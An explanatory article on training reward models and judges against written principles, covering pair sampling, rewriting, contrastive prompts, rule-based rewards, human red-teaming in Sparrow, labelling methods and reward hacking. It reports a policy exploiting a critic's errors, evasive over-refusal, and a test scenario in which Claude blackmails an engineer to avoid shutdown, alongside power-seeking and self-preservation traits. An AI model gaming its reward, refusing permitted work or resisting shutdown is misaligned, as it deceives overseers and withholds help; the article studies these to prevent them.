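# Training reward models on responses that follow or break written principles, and how models learn to exploit them

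## What a principle-guided reward model is

A principle-guided reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses by how well they comply with written principles. Developers use those scores to train the language model to comply more often. A principle states what a response should or should not do. For example, a response should not threaten anyone, and a refusal should not scold the user. Different companies call a set of principles a constitution, a specification or a rule list. DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published versions of the method since 2022.

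The reward model's score is an imperfect estimate of how well a response follows the written principles. Training a model to raise this score can teach it to exploit errors in the estimate, which researchers call reward hacking.

### The policy and the critic

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write a response, a program randomly draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. One prompt can therefore yield many different responses, some likely and some very rare. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a situation. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

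The critic is whatever scores the responses during training. (Textbooks also use the word for the value function, a different component that isn't involved here.) The policy produces responses to a prompt, the critic gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This process then repeats with new responses.

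*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how this differs from textbook reinforcement learning. The response does not determine the next prompt, the reward arrives once for the whole response, and the policy starts as a capable pretrained model instead of a random one. The reward also comes from a model that the developers built. A video game's score is itself the goal, whereas a reward model's score is an attempt to measure something else and can be wrong.

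Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the principles call for a short apology and a plain statement that the assistant cannot help, with nothing added. In the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) built their training data for such requests from the kinds of responses below. The scores come from a variant of their experiment in which they set the values by hand.

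| Response | Sample wording | Hand-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Brief polite refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 1 |
| Judgmental refusal | "That request is reprehensible." | −1/3 |
| Off-topic reply | "Let's talk about pizza instead!" | −1/3 |
| Forbidden content | Instructions for the bomb | −1 |

The judgmental refusal and the off-topic reply tie. Both withhold the instructions, and neither is the refusal that the principles ask for.

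### What training maximises

The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is a response that the policy π produces, and r(x, y) is the critic's score. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score across prompts and the policy's responses to them. Maximising it alone would push the policy toward whatever the critic scores highest.

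The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. To compute it, one samples responses from the policy and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and grows large when the policy favours responses that the starting model would hardly ever have given. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so increasing it keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less free to change in ways that increase reward.

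The bomb request can illustrate the trade-off between the average score and the KL penalty, using invented probabilities. Suppose the four responses in the table are the only ones possible, and the starting model gives them, in order, 40, 30, 10 and 20 per cent of the time. Its average score is about 0.07. If training shifted the shares to 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, the average score would rise to 0.85, at a KL divergence of 0.56. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.06, so the shift still raises the total considerably. With β at 2, the penalty is 1.12 and the total falls to −0.26, which is lower than the starting model's 0.07.

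Developers accept this drawback because the starting model already writes fluent and varied text, and training against a critic may not preserve those qualities. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, added the penalty to stop their policy from collapsing into a single high-reward response. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the signs that a training run has gone too far. But the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, without regard to the principles, so it penalizes a shift toward better refusals as much as an equally large shift toward a trick that fools the critic.

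### Why developers wrote the principles down

In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labellers compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. RLHF works well enough that companies still use it, but its labels have some drawbacks.

Lambert estimates that a single human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Human labels also go out of date. When a company changes its policy on what the assistant may discuss, the old labels still reflect the old policy, and somebody has to find and redo them. Mu and colleagues describe how labellers fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions, a problem that more money would not obviously fix. In one of their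 experiments, some labellers ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is of no use to a user in another country.

In *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that no one can feasibly summarise their combined effect. Publishing the labels would do little to show what they reward. The sixteen principles the paper uses for harmlessness fit on a page or two, and a reader can object to a particular line. A developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite the line and have a language model produce new labels.

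Writing principles down doesn't settle what they mean. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the labelling model to decide what harm is, and they prefer narrow rules about apologies, tone and content. A language model's labels cost less than human ones, but they also tend to have different errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Random errors by many labellers tend to cancel out, but a labelling model repeats its habits across many labels, and a policy can learn to exploit these consistent errors.

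### Reward models and judges

A reward model, in the strict sense, learns from labelled responses. Its developers adjust its weights until its scores agree with the labels, and it then returns a number for any response. In Constitutional AI, a language model uses the principles to compare two responses, and the reward model learns from these comparisons without receiving the principles as input. The rule reward model for Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent, instead took a dialogue and one written rule as input and estimated the probability that the agent had broken that rule.

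A judge is a general language model that receives the principle in its prompt and gives a verdict, without special training on labelled responses. Mu and colleagues asked their judge narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as scores. Their method still involved some training, because they fitted a small set of weights to combine those scores and added the result to the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. But the principles stayed in the prompts, where a developer can edit them without retraining the judge. Mu and colleagues count this as a main advantage, because turning rules into labels and then training a reward model on those labels can lose part of the rules.

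The training algorithm uses the number r(x, y) in the objective above the same way whether it came from trained weights or from a prompted verdict. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, therefore treats every critic as an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want, and groups reward models, judges and rubric graders together as targets of one class of exploitation. This argument from the structure of training gives good reason to expect the same pressure on every critic, but it doesn't show which kind has errors that are easier to find.

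### What counts as reward hacking

The critic's score is a proxy for the compliance with the principles that the designers want but cannot compute. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises this proxy reward by exploiting its errors, while the intended quality stays flat or falls. Wang and colleagues use a somewhat narrower definition, which requires the intended quality to fall. The wider definition also covers a policy whose refusals grow steadily more flowery because the critic overrates flowery refusals, even if they comply with the principles no less than before.

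In the bomb example, a critic might learn to treat an apology as the sign of a good refusal. It might then score a response that apologises and gives the instructions nearly as high as a real refusal, or higher if the apology is long. If training makes such responses common, the average score rises while the model follows the principle less often, which is a simple example of reward hacking.

Failing to learn is different from reward hacking. Suppose that after training, a policy still gives the instructions one time in five, and the critic marks each of those responses −1. The proxy reward is correctly low, and more or better training may well help. Under reward hacking, more training tends to make matters worse, because the score is already rising for the wrong reason. Lambert similarly distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and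 badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward can score well on new prompts too, because the measure itself is flawed.

A badly chosen principle can also produce bad behaviour without any reward hacking. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two responses. Answering every sensitive question with "I can't answer that" is harmless, and Anthropic's assistant became evasive in this way. Bai and colleagues trace the behaviour to what the workers rewarded. They think the wording of the instruction was the likely reason, though they mention another feature of the data collection that may have contributed. If they are right, the reward model had correctly learned a badly chosen criterion. For the comparison tests in the Constitutional AI paper, they instead told workers to prefer a response that explained its objections over an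 evasive one when both were equally harmless.

A bad principle differs from a hacked critic only if the target is compliance with the principle as written. Wang and colleagues use "true objective" to mean everything the developers want, which makes a bad principle one more way for the proxy to diverge from that objective. Compliance is the more useful target for anyone repairing a system, because a bad principle needs to be rewritten, while better wording won't fix a critic that misapplies a good one.

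### From rules to rubrics

Sparrow came first, in 2022. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules and showed a human participant one of them for each conversation. The participant tried to make the agent break that rule, then reported whether it had. The researchers trained their rule reward model on these reports, and the finished agent broke the targeted rule in 8 per cent of such attempts. Later that year, Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels with about 183,000 comparisons that a language model made using the sixteen principles, while human labels still supplied the signal for helpfulness. In 2024, OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards used no reward model for the safety rules and fed the judge's verdicts directly into training.

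Rubrics came next. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a single prompt, which a grader uses to compute the reward. Lambert says interest grew in late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, to tasks where no program can. He considers the method established by 2026 for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. One of his examples is a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Half of its ten criteria are hard rules (there must be exactly five artefacts, from different cultures and periods), and half are softer principles about clarity and style.

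Writing such a list by hand for every training prompt would be very slow, so a language model usually does it. Lambert reprints a template for science questions that specifies 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights from 1 to 5 for things a good answer should contain and negative weights for common mistakes. People wrote all 23 of Sparrow's rules, but with rubrics, a language model often both writes the criteria and grades the responses against them.

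## How the compliant and violating responses are produced

To train a reward model on a principle, developers need responses that follow it and responses that break it. Violations are often harder to get because a reasonably well-behaved model seldom breaks a rule in response to ordinary questions. Glaese and colleagues found that Sparrow's starting model rarely produced harmful language unless a user tried to provoke it. They therefore based their harm rules on the published literature, then looked for conversations in which the model would break them.

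Developers have published at least five ways to produce compliant and violating responses. In some, a model violates a principle by accident. In others, it does so on instruction, and in one, a person coaxes it into the violation.

### Two answers to one prompt

The simplest method is to give a model the same prompt twice. For the second stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them while red teaming, which means trying to get a model to say something harmful. A language model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing a few examples. For each prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A separate language model then used one of the principles to choose the better response, giving one comparison per prompt.

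This procedure doesn't ensure that one response complies and the other doesn't. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt tend to be similar, so both may well be acceptable or both bad. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the method with LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, and gives an example in which a user wants to make an insulting claim about somebody. One response suggests posting it in a tweet, and the other suggests wording it more generally. Both help the user to do something unethical. The labelling model still preferred the second, with a probability of 0.58, and about 60 per cent of the pairs in the paper's data showed an even weaker preference.

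Such pairs are useful because their responses differ in small ways, as do the ordinary answers a critic has to choose between during training. Yang and colleagues accept that classifiers usually benefit from examples near the boundary between two classes. But they object that a model's labels may be very unreliable there, in which case it could be better to leave those examples out.

### Rewriting a bad answer

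The first stage of Constitutional AI turned violating responses into compliant ones. It used a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. For each provoking prompt, the procedure ran as follows.

1. The model answers the prompt. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app (an invented one) for doing so.
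2. A fixed instruction asks the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions both problems.
4. The rewrite replaces the original answer, and the loop starts again with a principle drawn at random.

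Bai and colleagues ran four rounds per prompt, producing about 731,000 rewrites. They used these for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote the response pairs for training the reward model, so the rewrites themselves weren't part of that training data. Other developers have since paired the original answer with its rewrite and labelled the rewrite as better.

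That label is probably right about harm in most cases. Bai and colleagues report that the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of later rewrites was harder to see by reading the responses. Reward models trained on human labels gave higher harmlessness scores but lower helpfulness scores after each round. A critic trained on pairs of originals and rewrites could therefore also learn to treat less helpful answers as more compliant.

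Bai and colleagues found that large models rewrote responses about as well without criticizing them first, but small models did worse. They also looked through samples from their largest model and found that its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewrites were generally less harmful anyway. They kept the criticism step because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, but they expected it to make the rewrites more varied.

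### Opposite instructions

Yang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), in which the label is known before anyone reads the responses. A program makes two versions of each prompt, one with a short added phrase asking for a harmless response and the other with a phrase asking for a harmful one. The same model answers both, and the program records the answer to the "harmless" version as the better one. For the user with the insulting claim, one answer calls it a bad idea and warns that it could have serious consequences, while the other begins "By all means, please do".

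For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote sixteen pairs of phrases, modelled on the sixteen principles in Constitutional AI, and used them on slightly more than 40,000 conversations. The phrases in a pair should push the responses in opposite directions on the chosen principle but otherwise look as similar as possible. Yang and colleagues advise developers to give similarity priority, because any other difference between the phrases can show up in the responses. For instance, if the "harmless" phrase also asked for detail, the compliant responses would tend to be longer, and a critic could learn to reward length.

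To test the labels separately from the responses, the researchers kept the contrasting responses but had a language model relabel each pair. They trained one policy on each set of labels and asked GPT-4 which policy gave the more harmless answers. When a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights had produced the data, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original automatic labels in 86 per cent of comparisons. With a 30-billion-weight model, it preferred that policy in only 55 per cent, and on a separate story-outlining task it preferred the policy trained on the relabelled pairs 64 per cent of the time. The small model could write a good and a bad answer on request much more reliably than it could tell them apart afterwards, but this difference had mostly disappeared in the larger model. Today's models are far more capable than either, so automatic labels have probably lost much of this advantage,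 though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

Being certain of the labels also didn't make the reward model very accurate. Yang and colleagues compared their reward models with human judgements on 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's earlier data, separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on data from the smaller LLaMA agreed with people 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent for pair sampling and 50 per cent for random guessing. With the larger LLaMA, agreement rose to 55.9 per cent, and to 45.7 per cent for pair sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that the human labels also contain errors, which could explain some of the disagreement. Another likely reason is that training on pairs with an obvious difference does little to prepare a reward model for the closer cases that people had judged.

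The RLCD policies did better than those percentages suggest. Human raters compared the harmlessness of the RLCD policy with that of a policy trained by pair sampling, with 4.5 each being a tie. RLCD won by 5.62 to 3.38 with the smaller model's data, and by 4.71 to 4.29 with the larger model's.

The method also has no safeguard against a model that ignores its instructions. If the model gives a harmless answer to the "harmful" prompt, the pair still enters the training set with the usual label.

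### Violations written to order

Mu and colleagues also told a model what kind of response to write, but they specified the faults in more detail and checked the results. Their pipeline starts from a policy document.

1. Researchers sort possible requests into categories and decide how the assistant should respond to each. A request for criminal advice gets a firm refusal, a user who talks about wanting to self-harm gets a gentler one, and a request to classify a hateful text gets an answer.
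2. They break each kind of response down into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request", and mark which ones are desirable.
3. For each prompt they choose four combinations of traits. For a firm refusal these follow the pattern of the bomb example: one ideal response, two with randomly chosen flaws, and one containing the forbidden material.
4. A helpful-only model receives instructions for each combination and writes a response.
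5. Classifiers check that the response has the intended traits. If it doesn't, the model tries again.

With about 6,700 prompts and four responses to each, this gave roughly 27,000 responses. The ideal ones also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

The two flawed responses are the main advantage over a simple contrast between harmful and harmless responses. A refusal that scolds the user is harmless but still breaks a principle, and a critic trained only on refusals paired with bomb instructions is unlikely to learn to score it lower. The pipeline also covers over-refusal. Nearly half of the training prompts were ones that should be answered, and for those the unacceptable response was a refusal.

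Instructing a model to write violations only covers the flaws that someone has listed. The responses may also be exaggerated. A model told to be judgmental may write something much blunter than the faint condescension a policy would produce without being told to, and a classifier that checks for judgmental language will accept the blunt version. Mu and colleagues don't measure how closely the instructed violations resemble the ones a policy produces on its own.

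The up-front human work was small. Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the classifiers' prompts over several rounds. For comparison, Mu and colleagues had people build a dataset for the same prompts. Annotators with months of experience sampled four responses to each prompt, replaced some to get a wider range of quality, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. The researchers describe weekly audits of such work and had to explain repeatedly what they meant by "diverse" responses.

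How much data a developer needs depends on what they are training. Mu and colleagues used the generated responses to fit the small set of weights that combines the judge's scores, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. A full reward model has far more weights. When Mu and colleagues cut the human-made dataset to 518 responses, the resulting policy was slightly worse at avoiding both unsafe content and over-refusal. They suspect that so few examples could not teach the reward model where refusals should stop, but the comparison is rough because different people labelled the two datasets.

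### People trying to break a rule

In Sparrow's adversarial probing, Glaese and colleagues had people try to make the agent break a named rule. Successful attempts produced violations, and failed ones produced compliant responses under pressure, which are harder to get from friendly users. The team collected 14,576 dialogues this way. Their training data contained about 27,500 ratings because a dialogue could be rated on more than one rule.

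The critic had far more violations to learn from for some rules than for others, and some of the most serious rules had the fewest. The rule against claiming to have feelings or opinions received 4,302 ratings, of which 41 per cent, or roughly 1,760, recorded a violation. The rule against sexual aggression received 284 ratings, of which 13 per cent, or about 37, recorded a violation, and the rule against threats had about 47 violations. This was partly because Glaese and colleagues limited how much harmful material their participants would see. They set budgets for sensitive topics, started on the more harmful rules later in the project and let people skip tasks to protect their well-being.

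In a test with 1,078 dialogues, half of the participants tried to make the agent break a specific rule, and half tried to make it say anything harmful. Participants given a specific rule were more likely to get a violation of that rule. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people think of as a harm even when it appears in a list of examples. But the broader instruction also led to kinds of harm that none of the specific rules covered. These appeared in at least 19 of 566 dialogues, and all involved misinformation or hazardous information.

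A language model can write some of the provoking questions in place of a person. Glaese and colleagues had one write lists of medical, legal, sexual and other sensitive questions, and used these to start conversations during reinforcement learning. This removes the need for a human attacker in those conversations, but a person or model still has to judge whether the reply broke a rule.

### What each method gives up

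None of these papers compares all five methods, so the entries below are judgements based on how each one works.

| Method | Cost | Certainty of the label | Subtlety of the violations | Closeness to what the policy will write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers to one prompt | Low | Low when the answers are similar | High | High if the policy's starting model writes them |
| Original and rewrite | Low | Good for harm, weaker after the first round | Low at first, higher in later rounds | Mixed, since the rewrite follows extra instructions |
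| Opposite instructions | Lowest, with no labelling step | Known in advance but unchecked | Mostly low | Lower, since both answers follow extra instructions |
| Written to order | Moderate, mostly at the start | High for traits the classifiers can detect | Graded, within a fixed list of flaws | Lower, for the same reason |
| Human probing | Highest | A person's judgement of one named rule | Varied, and sometimes unexpected | High, though under unusual pressure |

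The main trade-off is that pairs whose responses differ a lot are easy to label but become less useful as the policy improves. After some training, a policy will seldom encourage a user to spread an insult, so a critic that can only recognise encouragement helps little. The critic has to distinguish a good refusal from a slightly worse one, and pairs with an obvious difference contain few such comparisons.

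Subtle pairs are useful only if the labels are accurate enough. If a labelling model is wrong on 40 of 100 close pairs, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by only 20. If those errors also share a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, the critic may learn the pattern instead of the principle. With 5 wrong labels in 100, the margin is 90. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that developers with a sufficiently accurate labelling model could deliberately make the two responses more alike than they would be by chance.

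The rewriting and writing-to-order methods both used a helpful-only model, and the opposite-instructions method used a base model with no safety training. A model that reliably refuses to write harmful text would be a poor source of violating responses, so a developer has to keep a less restricted model in-house to make training data for the safer one.

### On-policy and off-policy examples

On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the current policy. All other responses are off-policy, including those from other models, people, an earlier version of the policy, or the same model under special instructions. The difference matters because a critic's scores are most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and the policy's responses change during training.

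Bai and colleagues used the same fine-tuned model to write the response pairs and to start reinforcement learning. They suspected that this would give better results because the policy's responses would resemble the reward model's training examples, at least early in the run, but they report no experiment with pairs from a different model. Most of the provoking prompts used in reinforcement learning were still new to the reward model. It had been trained on comparisons for the original 182,831, and reinforcement learning added 491,142 more, or about 2.7 new prompts for each original one.

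A fixed dataset can't stay on-policy for long, so Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow, had people probe and rate the improved version, added the new data to the old and trained again. Repeating the human probing is expensive, whereas sampling pairs from an updated policy takes little beyond computing time and labels. Sparrow's data was still far from purely on-policy, since about 23,000 of the roughly 73,000 comparisons behind its helpfulness reward came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quoted evidence.

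Special instructions cause a less visible mismatch. In RLCD, the model that generates the responses may be the same one developers are about to train, but its prompt includes a phrase that won't be in the policy's prompts during reinforcement learning. The phrase makes some otherwise rare responses common. This helps developers find violations, but it gives the critic fewer examples of the mistakes the policy makes unprompted. Developers could combine the methods, using written violations for rare, serious faults and fresh samples from the policy for common, subtle ones. The argument for this is plausible, but it is based on how critics learn, not on any measured comparison in these papers.

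### What Anthropic said in 2026

Anthropic now has Claude produce much of this material. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, sets out the current principles and lists several Claude models among its contributors. In a post introducing the document, Anthropic says Claude uses it to construct several kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Such rankings can be used to train a critic. The post doesn't include quantities or a description of how Claude generates the responses it ranks.

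Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains reasons and relies on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. A developer can turn a rule such as "refusals should contain a short apology" into a yes-or-no check almost word for word, but a model has to interpret a passage about balancing honesty with compassion before the developer can check responses against it.

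Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one pipeline in detail in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from taking unethical actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their dataset consists of conversations where a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma.

1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections.
2. They generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes.
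3. Claude drafts the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviews the draft and improves it.
5. A model answers the prompt, with an extra instruction to respond in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The last step, a rewrite derived from the 2022 rewriting loop, had by far the largest effect of the steps tested. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on the full dataset reduced its rate of misbehaviour in the test scenarios from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Without the final rewrite, the rate fell only to 19 per cent. Leaving out the improvement of the prompts resulted in a rate of 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

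These examples were used for imitation, so they don't show that rewritten responses make a better critic. A model that imitates examples benefits from answers better than its own. Kutasov and colleagues found that carefully improved answers worked better than the model's ordinary ones, even when both showed the right behaviour. But a critic has to score whatever the policy writes, including mediocre answers, which a dataset of excellent answers doesn't contain.

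Before building the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test ones. A prompted judge filtered out transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved, and training on about 10,000 that passed lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22 to 15 per cent. They also tried choosing transcripts by their scores from the reward model Anthropic was using for RLHF, but the result was worse. They believe this reward model was poorly calibrated on appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. In the scenarios, the assistant acted on its own through software tools, while most of Anthropic's alignment training data at the time of Claude 4 came from ordinary chat.

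## How responses are labelled against the principles

After a developer collects responses, a labeller (a person or a language model) judges them against the principles. Labels come in two basic forms. A comparative label records which of two responses fits a principle better. An absolute label records whether a single response breaks a rule, or whether a particular statement about it is true.

A comparative label always marks one response as better, even when both break the principle, such as two responses that help a user spread an insult. Absolute labels can mark both as violations, but they treat two compliant responses as equal even if one follows the principle much better.

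### Comparing two responses

In Constitutional AI, the labelling model receives a multiple-choice question in roughly this form:

```
Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant:
[the conversation so far]
[one principle, worded as a question]
Options:
(A) [first response]
(B) [second response]
The answer is:
```

Under one of the principles, the labelling model had to pick the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Bai and colleagues also put a few solved examples before the question, because the labelling model was a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

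The model doesn't need to write anything. A program reads the log-probabilities that it assigns to (A) and (B) as the answer. Suppose these are −0.9 and −2.3. The program turns them back into probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{-0.9}}{e^{-0.9}+e^{-2.3}}\approx\frac{0.407}{0.407+0.100}\approx 0.80$$

The result, 0.80 for (A) and 0.20 for (B), is a soft label. A hard label would round it to 1 and 0.

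Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when the model gave an answer a probability of 0.8, it was right about 80 per cent of the time. Among 100 calibrated labels of 0.55, about 45 favour the worse response. Hard labels would train the reward model as if all 100 were certain, whereas soft labels keep the probability at 0.55.

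A labelling model may also favour a response because of its position in the list. A developer can ask the question twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the answers, as Henneking and Beger did in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025). If the model gives a response 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the label becomes 0.70.

### Labels made after written reasoning

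Bai and colleagues also had the labelling model reason in writing before it answered. This made large models noticeably more accurate on 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the model usually named the better option at the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave were near 0 or 1 and no longer reflected how close the decision had been. Policies trained with these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

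The remedy was to clamp the labels, or limit them to a fixed range. Clamping to 0.20–0.80 improved the results slightly, and clamping to 0.40–0.60 improved them further. With the narrower range, a label of 0.98 becomes 0.60. Since nearly all the labels started near 0 or 1, nearly all of them must have ended up at 0.40 or 0.60. Clamping therefore makes the labels less extreme but doesn't recover the lost information about which comparisons were close.

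Another option is to sample several pieces of reasoning for each pair and average the answers. If four out of five favour (A), the label is about 0.8. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five samples slightly improved accuracy on the test comparisons, but each label then requires five pieces of reasoning.

Later work supports keeping the probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging a judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking its most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. When the researchers used the average to score or compare responses, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. However, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a reasoning mode made a small model, Qwen 3 4B, more resistant to every bias tested, including the preference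 for responses in a particular position. Reasoning may help a judge ignore irrelevant features but also obscure its uncertainty, so a developer who uses it needs another way to measure that uncertainty.

### One principle at a time

For each comparison, Bai and colleagues used a program to pick one of the sixteen principles at random and showed the labelling model only that one, so each principle was used for roughly 11,400 labels. They report that the resulting reward model was notably more robust than one trained with the same principle for every label. A likely reason is that an odd phrase in one principle can then distort only about a sixteenth of the data.

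However, the drawn principle may not suit the pair. Many of the sixteen principles covered harm in general, but some targeted a specific kind and gave little guidance on responses that do another kind of harm. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, suggest that averaging the verdicts under all the principles might produce better labels. They did not test this because each comparison would need a separate call to the labelling model for every principle.

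Bai and colleagues noticed overly harsh responses, so they rewrote some principles to discourage choosing over-reactive or accusatory responses. The trained model's behaviour seemed to improve, but they judged this by reading responses and reported no measurements.

### Yes-or-no statements

Mu and colleagues use narrow yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions. A judge model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" serve as a soft version of an absolute label. They chose a helpful-only model as the judge because it was more precise at identifying forbidden content.

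They tested judges of four sizes for accuracy on their 518 hand-labelled responses. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4. The others were trained with about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 per cent as much compute. The table shows the judges' average accuracy over all statements and their accuracy on four of them.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All statements, average | 43.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 93.6 |
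| Clearly says it cannot comply | 5.6 | 94.4 | 29.1 | 98.3 |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 88.8 |
| Uses threatening language | 2.9 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| Answers completely and accurately | 37.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 82.9 |

The averages rise steadily, but the scores for individual statements don't. The small and medium judges were wrong about added content roughly nine times out of ten, which is far worse than guessing and regular enough for a policy to exploit. The large judge was weakest on whether an answer was complete and accurate, which requires knowing the subject as well as recognising a phrase. The figures may also be somewhat too high, since the researchers tuned the prompts on the same set.

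The reward for a firm refusal combined judgements on fifteen statements. A judge with an independent 6.4 per cent chance of error on each would get all fifteen right only about 37 per cent of the time, but misjudging one statement seldom reverses a ranking, because the others still count. With the large judge, the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal refusal in only 0.28 per cent of comparisons. For prompts that the assistant should answer, the error rate was 1.52 per cent with the large judge and 32.67 per cent with the extra-small one. The test responses came from the pipeline in which classifiers had already checked for the intended traits, so a low error rate is partly a result of how the researchers built the test.

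Errors can also arise before anyone looks at the response. The labeller first has to decide what kind of response the prompt calls for, because a refusal follows the principles for some prompts and breaks them for others. Human labels matched Mu and colleagues' automatic labels on 85 per cent of the prompts automatically marked as ones to answer, 90 per cent of those marked for firm refusal and 96 per cent of those marked for gentle refusal. If the automatic label is wrong, the wrong behaviour can be rewarded even when every yes-or-no question about the response is answered correctly.

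Judge quality also affected the trained policies. Those trained with smaller judges avoided unsafe content about as well as those trained with larger ones, but refused more requests they should have answered.

### Specific or general principles

Mu and colleagues object to general instructions, but Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a general principle can achieve. They wanted a model to avoid five traits: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity of its own. They produced one set of labels using four principles about each trait, and another using nine principles that all expressed roughly the same idea, that the assistant should do what is best for humanity. One of the nine is to choose the response that someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

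In their most controlled comparison, Kundu and colleagues labelled the same response pairs using either general or specific principles. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then tested both models on nine sets of questions, each question having a harmless answer and a risky one. For some traits, the model trained with general principles did almost as well as the other. It did worst on questions about self-identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest this is because the connection between an AI's claims to an identity and the good of humanity is less clear.

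General principles also covered harms that nobody had listed. A reward model trained with these principles on a wider range of prompts learned to recognise toxic and unethical responses, although its training data didn't target such responses. On 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had agreed which response was more harmless, it did better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. When Kundu and colleagues added human helpfulness labels and trained a policy on the combined data, crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as one trained with Constitutional AI's principles. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival.

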